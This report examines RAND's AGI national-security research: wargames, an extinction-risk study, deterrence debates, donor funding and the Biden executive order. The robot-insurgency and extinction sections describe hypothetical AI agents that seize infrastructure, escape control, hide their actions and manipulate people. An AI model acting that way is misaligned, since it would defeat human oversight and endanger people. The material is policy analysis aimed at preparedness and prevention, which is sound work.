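3. Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction. AGI might coach people through work that now takes years of training, the danger that RAND's biological tests try to measure.
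4. Artificial entities with agency. An AI system might act so independently that it becomes a player in world affairs, and people might lose control of it.
5. Instability. Countries racing toward AGI might miscalculate or attack early, even if nobody ever builds it.

Mitre and Predd note that new technologies have rarely produced a decisive weapon immediately. Countries have usually gained more from adopting an invention well than from having it first. If that holds for AGI, the organizational weaknesses that Tarraf and colleagues found in the Pentagon in 2019 could matter as much as which country trains the best model.

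In a June 2025 talk summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a US government that fears a Chinese wonder weapon has a reason to hurry its developers. They would then have less time to check that a model stays under human control, and Chinese leaders who saw the Americans speeding up might decide to act before it was too late. Strict limits on who can use the best models would hinder terrorists, but also the hospitals and factories whose use of AI makes a country stronger.

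Mitre and Predd don't estimate how likely each problem is, so their list doesn't settle these choices. It is more useful for testing plans that focus on one problem, because anyone who proposes to win the race to AGI, or to stop it, has to explain how the plan would affect the others.

### How a "Day After AGI" game works

RAND examines possible responses to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its "Day After AGI" games, which run on a platform called Infinite Potential. RAND had used the same method to study nuclear proliferation before adapting it in the 1990s to a crisis involving attacks on information systems, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

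*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI's effects could be very large but are so uncertain that the government probably can't deal with most of them through laws made in advance. Policy is more likely to develop through crises, so RAND uses games to learn beforehand what officials would need in one.

A session lasts two hours, requires no preparation and has ten to 16 players, whom RAND chooses for their careers and knowledge. In many sessions they play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. Players represent the interests of their assigned department but don't have to imitate the person who runs it. A session goes roughly like this:

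1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that politics and technology are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them.
2. The players ask questions, work out what the crisis means for US security, and discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared.
3. They recommend a response to the president.
4. The crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players hear a second briefing and reconsider.
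5. The facilitator asks them to evaluate their earlier choices. Some groups also work backward and discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

The players have to produce advice, not a written plan. A notetaker records the issues their decisions depend on, the capabilities they wish they had, and the "playbooks" (plans prepared for a particular kind of emergency) they want. RAND analysts who watched the games then compare the notes from several sessions of the same scenario and write an after-action report.

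Including needs that the players only implied gives the analysts a lot of discretion. Smith and colleagues do not describe any check on whether a second analyst would have identified the same needs from the same conversation.

After about a year of games, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

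### The robot insurgency

Four groups played the Robot Insurgency scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. It opens with a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

A week later in the game, the government learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate with anyone, so the players have to guess the agents' goals.

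The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States might need to mobilize to deter Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. The players wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. The government could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so players in every session wanted better ways to trace an attack.

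The scenario's design partly explains this finding, because the opening briefing withholds the attacker's identity and the designers made attribution one of the players' decisions. The players' advice also shows how sharply the responses conflict, which suggests that the government would have no safe middle course while it investigated. The players considered some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, including strengthening defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

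The players were also unsure how to switch off dangerous machines, which systems were most vulnerable, and whether the government could organize a shutdown, since private companies, some of them foreign, make and run most of these machines. Some players suggested physical switches, because a compromised robot might ignore a software command. But a network of shutdown switches would also be a target for attackers, as would the chip licensing that Kulp and his co-authors proposed.

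The main capabilities that players asked for, with the difficulties they raised, were these:

| Capability | Purpose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Identify the attacker and find countermeasures | Most AI experts work for private companies |
| Targeted shutdown of machines and infrastructure | Stop the spread without stopping everything | Many companies would have to cooperate at short notice |
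| Means of attacking a rogue AI | Contain or destroy it | Ideas ranged from isolating one data center to electromagnetic pulse weapons |
| Secure communications | Coordinate with companies and allies | The AI may already control ordinary networks |
| Backup systems for finance, food and health care | Keep essential services running | The original systems may be beyond repair |
| Private channel to China | Coordinate against a rogue AI | It has to exist before the crisis |

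They also wanted options for deterring other states from exploiting the crisis.

The playbooks cover diplomacy, targeted shutdowns, messages to the public, rules of engagement against an AI, and ways to keep AI research going during a cyberattack. In every session some players thought that only AI-enabled defenses could counter AI-enabled attacks. Such defenses would be difficult to combine with a plan to isolate data centers, since the defenders would need computing power too.

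Players disagreed most openly about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The games are better evidence of what informed analysts think is missing than of how a real cabinet would behave or advise a president. By RAND's count, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, seven were current or former senior officials, whom RAND calls principals, and ten were current or former government staff. The third session had 11 analysts, one government staff member and no principals. The fourth was the only session in which every player had government experience.

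Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario and give players some of these capabilities, such as a quick way to trace the attack. If players with a capability made the same mistakes as players without it, the government would have less reason to pay for it.

### Twenty-six games of economic disruption

On 16 November 2026, RAND published *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, by Tobias Sytsma and three RAND colleagues. The report examines crises in which the main concern is the economy rather than a cyberattack, and combines observations from 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players from government, business and civil society faced either an "Economic Crisis" scenario or a "Business and Civil Society" scenario, in which advanced AI causes profound economic disruption and also threatens social order and technical control.

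The main finding is that AGI could cause disruption faster than the government could manage with any of its current tools. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could very quickly displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets.

The speed matters because those safety nets were designed for ordinary job losses. Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, on the assumption that people will find similar work. If AI replaced a whole occupation within a year, there might be no similar work to find. Retraining would help little if AI then took over the new occupation too. Payroll tax revenue would also fall just as more people needed support.

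Sytsma and colleagues describe the issues players raised, the capabilities and playbooks they wanted, and recommendations for preparing before such a crisis. These reflect what players believed would be necessary, so they are a reasonable agenda for planning but don't show that a particular policy would work. An economist would still have to estimate how fast companies would adopt the technology, which workers would lose their jobs, and how much each form of support would cost.

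With 26 groups playing, the warning about jobs is unlikely to have come from one unusual group. All of them, though, started from a scenario in which AI had already caused profound disruption. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence of how people respond to that scenario, but it is almost no help in predicting whether the scenario will happen.

Companies and civil society groups might have to act before the government does. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examined what they could contribute, drawing on published research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises. It concluded that they could in some cases make up for gaps in government action. However, the companies best placed to slow a harmful deployment often profit from it.

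### What the games are evidence of

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. Players wanted closer monitoring of how dangerous abilities spread, earlier warning of outbreaks, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' responses depended on how much time they thought they had.

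Games are good at exposing gaps in plans and authority. If former senior officials can't name anyone who has the power to order robots shut down, either nobody has that power or the people who would need to know about it don't, and both problems are worth fixing. The games also show which decisions conflict, such as confronting China and asking for its help.

Like RAND's earlier war games, these games can't show how likely a crisis is, and Girven describes their goal as preparedness rather than prediction. They also don't establish priorities well, because players can ask for backup systems for the country's food supply without having to find the money. A government that bought everything players asked for might spend heavily on preparing for a robot insurgency that never happens and neglect a less dramatic threat that no game covered.

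Other researchers ran an earlier series of games called "Intelligence Rising". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on the experience of people who had led 43 of these games over four years. It reported that AI races were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial for preventing catastrophe. RAND's players also favored cooperation, wanting contact with China in every session once they knew they faced a rogue AI. But the designers of both series had decided in advance how dangerous AI would be.

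### Whether AI could kill everyone

RAND studied the most extreme danger in a different way, by looking for physical limits. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who also worked on the robot insurgency games, doubted that AI could cause human extinction. With his colleagues Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, he published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. He explained it to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

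The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. It asked whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried, not whether it would try. It counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilization. The team gave no probability because it doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

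Nuclear war appeared least able to cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to kill everyone. Fires in the most flammable places would produce less ash than the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland. Billions might die, but the team expected some people to survive and rebuild the population.

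Vermeer and his colleagues considered an engineered pandemic a plausible route to extinction, but they thought that a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. In a population of eight billion, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive. It would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent to leave fewer than 5,000. The team thought AI might help design a combination of pathogens that came close to that death rate. The hardest part would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves, which an AI would have to infect or kill in some other way.

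The team also distinguished ordinary climate change from deliberate warming. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred million tons of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists climate change as an unlikely route to extinction, which is right for ordinary warming but doesn't account for deliberate warming.

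An AI would have to get factories to make those gases without anyone stopping it, and the production would be very hard to hide. In 2018 and 2019, scientists detected unreported emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, and traced much of the increase to eastern China, although it amounted to only several thousand tons a year. The extinction scenario would require more than 10,000 times as much. But detection helps only if governments can still act on it.

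Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any route:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

They thought an AI would need all four to succeed, but did not rule out that developers could create such an AI, by accident or on purpose. They rejected a halt to AI development because it would sacrifice the technology's benefits. Instead they favored research on AI safety and measures that would be useful anyway, such as smaller nuclear arsenals, better pandemic surveillance and limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases.

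The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that this approach underestimates an AI that has already taken control. Such an AI could get some people to kill others or build weapons by giving them a false reason, as governments have done in past genocides. It would also have no need to hurry, so survivors could not wait out the danger in isolation.

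The objection is sound if AI has taken power, because most of RAND's obstacles depend on people who can still notice a plot and resist it. But it then depends on whether an AI could gain that much power, which the team's calculations about warheads and gases can't settle. RAND's list of four requirements is more relevant to that question, since an AI that met them would already be close to taking control. The study covers only three routes, so its findings can't exclude a method that nobody has described.

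### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that feared a rival's AGI might try to sabotage the project before it was finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that this threat could help keep the peace. Under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, rivals would sabotage its project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centers. The expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying.

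Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND replied that month in a commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They doubted the comparison with mutual assured destruction, under which a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, with incomplete knowledge of its rival's progress. The rival could also spread its computing across many sites or protect it better, so an attacker could not be confident that sabotage would work. Fear of acting too late could make a crisis more dangerous.

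Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered critics of the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that MAIM doesn't need to match nuclear deterrence exactly, because states will have strong reasons to interfere with a threatening AI project. They saw uncertainty about when to act as a reason to agree on clearer limits and improve communication and intelligence. They also considered the alternatives to MAIM worse.

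As MAIM's proponents argue, states do sabotage projects they fear. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Neither attack ended the program it targeted. Iraq turned to a larger secret effort, and Iran kept enriching uranium. As a way to keep the peace, MAIM remains open to RAND's main objection, which is that each side would need to know what would provoke an attack, and nobody has defined when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance. Inspections could help, but the technical methods that Baker and his colleagues examined are not ready.

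Mueller later helped develop an alternative. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

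This approach avoids some of the conflicts that Mitre described, since protecting a power grid doesn't threaten other countries. Military countermeasures are harder to distinguish from preparations for an attack, so they might still alarm a rival. The strategy also requires time to adapt. If AGI did produce a wonder weapon, a country that had prepared only to absorb the shock might lose before its preparations could help.

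## Philanthropic funding and the independence of the research

For many of its recent AI studies, RAND had no client, chose the questions itself and paid for the work with gifts. The best-documented donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Critics worry that such donors could influence what RAND finds, what it studies and whom it hires.

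Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism. The movement took shape around 2010 among people who compared charities by how much good each dollar did, and many of its followers give to global health or farm animal welfare. Others reason that human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so even slightly reducing its probability could matter more than other good works. They tend to see advanced AI and engineered pandemics as the most likely causes of extinction. Open Philanthropy has programs in all of these areas, and its recent gifts to RAND came from its AI and biosecurity programs.

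### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Between April 2023 and May 2025, Open Philanthropy announced at least $46 million in gifts to RAND and let Jason Matheny decide how to spend all of it.

| Date | Amount | Use | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program, research fund on emerging technology and security | Luke Muehlhauser |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, RAND's graduate school, a new China center | Luke Muehlhauser |
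| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program and research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| By May 2024 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | – |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP | Trevor Levin |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser |

Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, Levin worked on the same subject, and Snyder-Beattie led biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists the July 2024 gift briefly, without a recommender. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) describes the last gift in the table, which supported the same programs as the October 2023 gift but was less than a quarter of the size.

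The $46 million was spread over about three fiscal years, or roughly $15 million a year. That annual amount is 3.3 percent of RAND's revenue for the 2025 fiscal year and about a sixth of what RAND received that year from all contributions and foundations.

Open Philanthropy's gifts are a much larger share of the budgets of the centers that did the AI work. RAND's funding page does not list those budgets, but RAND's revenue per employee is about $225,000, so a center with 75 full-time staff, the size of CAST in early 2026, would cost roughly $17 million a year. The gifts could have covered most of that, although some of the money went to the graduate school and China research, and AI engineers probably cost more than the average employee. RAND as a whole could easily survive without this donor, but its frontier AI research would probably have been much smaller.

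These figures leave out Canary, the joint project with METR on testing AI models. Its money came through The Audacious Project, which pools contributions from many donors. METR reported in 2024 that The Audacious Project had raised about $38 million for Canary and that about $17 million would go to METR. The remaining $21 million or so was presumably for RAND's part.

### Other donors

RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which houses CAST, lists 19 philanthropic supporters. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures appear separately, although they largely manage the same fortune. The list also includes Longview, Founders Pledge and the German group Effektiv Spenden, which advise donors or raise money along effective altruist lines. Other supporters, such as The Pew Charitable Trusts, have no obvious connection to the movement.

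Another supporter is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $1,022,000 from him for the general support of TASP, including $490,000 that the fund had awarded in advance. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Two of RAND's AI donors have therefore invested in a company whose models and security RAND studies. A RAND report is unlikely to change the value of those investments much, but readers would not learn about them from a funding note that gives only a donor's name.

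RAND publishes the names of donors who gave at least $100,000 in the 2025 fiscal year, but not how much each gave. The listed donors include the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which all manage funds for other people, who recommend where the money goes. RAND notes that Coefficient Giving recommended the National Philanthropic Trust's unrestricted gift, but doesn't say who recommended the gifts from the other two. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much of RAND's philanthropic money comes from any one source.

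### How a discretionary gift differs from a contract

Foundation grants can be nearly as specific as contracts, in which RAND and the client agree on a question, a price and a deadline. In September 2025 the Gates Foundation awarded RAND about $2.3 million, over almost five years, to study how automatic enrollment policies affect students' achievement (Gates Foundation, *RAND Corporation*, 2025).

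Open Philanthropy's first dealings with RAND were of this kind. In 2014 Vermont's legislature required a report on legalizing marijuana but did not fund it. State officials found $20,000, but a RAND researcher thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000, so Good Ventures paid the remaining $103,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes the planned report, explains why RAND should write it, and lists the donors' doubts, including that RAND's rates seemed fairly high.

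The later gifts were not tied to a defined product. Matheny could use them to start a center before any agency had asked for one, pay for a study that no official wanted, or move money quickly when a new model appeared. The October 2023 gift is some evidence that he had this discretion. In June he had complained that a lack of flexible funding was holding back RAND's work on China, and he then put part of that gift, which came from an AI risk program, into a China center.

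But outsiders have more trouble judging a gift without a defined product, because they can't compare the result with a promised study. Open Philanthropy also explained the later gifts in much less detail. It wrote several pages about the risks and benefits of spending $103,000 in Vermont, but only a short paragraph and a list of uses about a gift 100 times as large. Its announcements report the gift and Matheny's allocation together, so they don't show whether he chose the uses before or after discussing them with Open Philanthropy.

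The arrangement also concentrates influence in one person, Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote of its April 2023 gift that it was impressed by his earlier work in government and at CSET, and believed RAND was "well-positioned to use such funding to great impact". That is a reasonable basis for a gift, but it means the money might stop if Matheny left or the donor lost confidence in him.

### RAND's rules and the notes in its reports

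RAND's standard funding note states that donors and grantors have no influence over findings or recommendations. RAND's *Philanthropically Supported Research* says the same about clients and adds that gifts help RAND take a long view and study controversial subjects. Neither statement covers the choice of topics, which RAND describes as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests".

RAND's most detailed public rules on conflicts of interest cover federally funded health research. In line with federal regulations, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* requires investigators to report financial interests relevant to their work. Such rules can identify a conflict when a researcher owns shares in a drug company, but they are not designed for a research center that gets much of its budget from one donor, because the interest then belongs to the institution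 and every employee shares it.

Funding notes in RAND's reports vary in how much they reveal. The 2024 report on securing model weights credits gifts from RAND supporters without naming any of them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) named Open Philanthropy as a source of funding, alongside other gifts and operating income, and explained that its money was for research at RAND's discretion. Their wording is clearly better, because someone reading only the 2024 report would not know which donors to consider, even though AI companies have since built that report's security levels into their policies.

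### Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust

Critics also point to Matheny's formal role at an AI company. In September 2023 Anthropic announced that he was one of five initial members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and was due to choose a majority of the board within four years. It also receives notice of certain major decisions. Anthropic's board picked the trustees, who were to have no financial interest in the company, after a yearlong search.

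The announcement does not give the start date of the trustees' one-year terms. Matheny left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic, as quoted in the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, said he wanted to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work.

A trustee without shares doesn't profit when the company does well, but he still has a duty to it, may learn confidential information, and can come to see its problems from the company's point of view. In 2023, Matheny also co-wrote RAND's interim paper on protecting model weights, whose advice was meant for a few companies, including Anthropic. It would have been better for him to decline the seat, since RAND was already building centers to study companies like Anthropic when he accepted it.

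The period was short, however, and no public evidence shows that the role changed a RAND finding. RAND's later assessments have criticized Anthropic, which objected in December 2026 that RAND had judged its security without seeing its internal systems.

### Whether donors influence findings

RAND's studies do not consistently make AI look as dangerous as its donors fear, which suggests that donors do not dictate its findings. The 2024 experiment on biological attack planning, which RAND paid for partly with gifts, found no measurable benefit from chatbots. In the extinction study, RAND researchers doubted that AI could easily kill everyone and rejected a halt to its development. The fund that recommended Tallinn's money for TASP also recommended $1.6 million of his money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which, by contrast, wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence.

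The report by Mitch and colleagues is a closer test because it names Open Philanthropy as a funder. The team studied seven sets of American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then compared four ways to improve security at AI developers, ranging from legal requirements for all developers of high-risk models to self-regulation with government support. They judged that mandatory standards would provide the most security but also burden companies the most. They did not recommend one option, because they thought the right choice depends on how dangerous officials believe AI is, and a less alarming view could justify voluntary measures. The report would have been useful to a donor who wanted a case for regulation, but it was hardly one-sided.

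On the present evidence, direct donor influence over RAND's findings seems unlikely. Published studies can't rule it out, because pressure from a donor could also lead RAND to drop a project or soften a sentence before publication. A reassuring result about the chatbots of 2023 is also weak evidence of independence, since a donor worried about future AI can accept it without changing its mind. RAND could offer stronger evidence by publicly listing its gift-funded studies when they begin, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that outsiders could see whether any went unpublished.

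### Whether donors influence the choice of questions

There is much more evidence that the funding influences which topics RAND studies. Most of the gifts came from Open Philanthropy's "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" program, and most of CAST's eight research areas concern theft, misuse or catastrophe. The eight areas do not include unfair hiring software or mistaken decisions by welfare agencies, though both already affect many people.

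Matheny had worried about engineered viruses for about two decades, and he named technological disaster as a priority in August 2022, eight months before the first gift in the table. Open Philanthropy did not need to pressure anyone, because it was funding a leader who already shared its concerns. RAND's assurance that donors do not influence its findings can therefore be true while their money still determines which subjects get dozens of researchers and which get none.

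The amount Open Philanthropy gave also bears on RAND's independence. According to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners*, the MacArthur Foundation gave RAND about $6.7 million between 1989 and 2014, for work on subjects including housing and international security. Open Philanthropy gave almost seven times as much in just over two years. Its gifts came in small installments, so RAND's managers had a reason to think about what would please the donor before the next installment, even if nobody raised the subject.

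The best defense of RAND's philanthropic funding is that someone had to pay for the work early. Few agencies were asking in 2022 how a foreign state might steal a model's weights, a question that now concerns the White House, Congress and AI companies. A donor who funds a neglected subject does the public a service if the subject turns out to matter. But the number of RAND reports about a danger is not a reliable measure of how serious it is, because it partly reflects what donors were willing to fund.

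### Recruitment from one circle

At least four of Open Philanthropy's six gifts for AI work supported RAND's technology policy training program. Open Philanthropy also intended part of its biosecurity money to build a "talent pipeline" in that field. RAND advertised its fellowships on an effective altruism website, so it sought candidates from the same community as its donors.

The overlap extends to organizations that might otherwise provide an outside check. The same 2025 round that recommended Tallinn's gift to TASP also recommended money for these groups:

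| Organization | Connection with RAND's work | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Partner in Canary | $548,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Co-wrote the Global Risk Index for biological tools | $565,000 |
| SecureBio | Ran separate tests of what AI models know about biology | $754,000 |
| GovAI | Analyzes AI companies' safety policies | $756,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Its director proposed deterrence by sabotage | $289,000 |

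Groups that share funding can still disagree, as when RAND researchers sharply criticized a proposal by the Center for AI Safety's director in March 2025, the month it appeared. But groups that disagree about how to prevent a catastrophe may both assume that one is likely enough to organize their work around. Their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than agreement between groups with different donors and backgrounds.

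Recruitment is the hardest of the three worries to test, because RAND does not publish its staff's views or affiliations. It has hired from outside the movement, and many of its senior staff came from the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Shared assumptions do less harm if someone challenges them before publication, so RAND could routinely send drafts on catastrophic risk to at least one reviewer who considers that risk exaggerated. This would cost very little.

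### Government money

Federal agencies, like donors, have an interest in the results of the research they fund. The federal government provides about 71 percent of RAND's revenue, down from about 83 percent around 2020. Federal funding rose over that period, from roughly $296 million to $334 million, but gifts and other income grew faster. Federal clients choose most of their own questions, may see drafts early, and can keep some results classified. In a 2019 assessment of the Pentagon's readiness for AI, RAND recommended more authority for the office that had commissioned the assessment. That office's successor, the CDAO, was still a RAND client in the 2025 fiscal year, as was the National Security Agency.

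Congress, auditors and voters can ask a federal agency why it paid for a study, while a private donor answers to almost nobody. But a researcher who depends on an agency for contracts may hesitate to criticize it, and a gift from someone else removes that difficulty. RAND researchers who criticized the chip export rules, for example, had no large contract to lose with the Commerce Department bureau that writes them. RAND's list of federal clients for the 2025 fiscal year includes the department only for work with its weather and oceans agency.

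## RAND's part in the Biden executive order and the scrutiny that followed

RAND staff helped the White House draft Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. That December, Politico reported on their role and on Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, and in September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz demanded a full account.

### What section 4 of the order required

The dispute concerns section 4, on safety and security. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or intended to develop. The term covered large general models that could seriously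 endanger security, the economy or public health, for instance by helping nonexperts make biological weapons. A company had to report:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how it protected them
- the results of its red-team tests, including tests for help with biological weapons, discovery of software flaws and the ability to self-replicate

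Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. About 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²³ operations in 90 days, so the lower threshold could have covered university laboratories as well as large companies.

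Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The requirement covered clusters in a single data center with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A company could train a reportable model in 90 days on about 32,500 H100s, about a third of the number in a reportable cluster. The government would still have learned of the model, but it would not have had a separate list of the sites where others might train one.

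The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The companies would also have to make sure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities.

The provisions on synthetic DNA were less strict. The White House science office had 180 days to set up a framework that would "encourage" suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who was buying. Agencies that pay for life sciences research were to require the scientists they fund to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, so a company with no federally funded customers could have ignored it.

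### What RAND confirmed and what the press reported

RAND was involved in the order, but the extent of its involvement is disputed. Cruz's letter to Jason Matheny, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Politico for most of its account. Cruz wrote that Matheny acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

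According to Cruz's summary, Politico went further and reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. The staff were RAND's senior information scientist, the title Jeff Alstott then held, and some of his colleagues. This is compatible with the description of RAND's contribution as an initial recommendation, which can be a long draft. Neither account shows how much of RAND's wording survived the White House's editing and other agencies' comments.

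VentureBeat, which summarized the Politico article that December, added that Matheny and Alstott had worked together in the Biden White House before they joined RAND. That helps explain why officials turned to them.

Sella Nevo, then head of the Meselson Center, told VentureBeat that neither he nor his center had been directly involved in the order or had known about it. He said their work had not affected its security rules, though it might have indirectly influenced other parts. He added that AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House had already included protecting model weights, months before RAND's interim paper on the subject. That timing is good evidence against the suggestion that the paper was the source of the rule. Nevo's statement about his center's involvement doesn't cover Alstott, who co-wrote the paper but worked at a different center.

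Critics then made broader claims about RAND's influence. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* describes the order as "heavily shaped" by RAND and treats this influence as part of a wider effort by people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Politico's reporting supports that description for section 4 at most. The order also set out policies on workers, civil rights, privacy, consumer protection, competition and immigration, and none of the accounts connects RAND with those policies.

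### Alstott's six recommendations beside the order

In his letter, Cruz made the more specific argument that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that a senior RAND official had given Congress. The official was Alstott, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. The table compares the recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) with section 4 of the order, which Cruz singled out.

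| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips must be reported and secured, and their operators must identify anyone running a very large computation | Owners report clusters about ten times as large. Cloud companies would report only foreign customers | Partial |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must maintain responsible security | Developers above the same threshold must report what security they have | Partial |
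| Independent assessors examine frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report their own test results. Nobody can block a release | Slight |
| A "safe harbor" lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No equivalent | None |
| Gene synthesis companies, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers must know their customers | A framework encourages suppliers to screen customers, backed by conditions on research funding | Partial |
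| All synthesized genetic material above a threshold, such as 50 base pairs, must be screened | The same framework covers screening of sequences, but sets no length | Partial |

Cruz's claim is therefore too strong. Section 4 covers five of Alstott's six subjects but requires less than he asked for on each. The difference is greatest for independent assessment. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the regulator can refuse permission. Under Biden's order, a company that found its model dangerous had to tell the government but could still release it.

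Section 4 also contains much that Alstott did not recommend. His recommendations correspond mainly to two of its eight subsections. Topics in the others include labels for AI-generated images, AI in critical infrastructure, models with freely available weights, and a memorandum on the military's use of AI.

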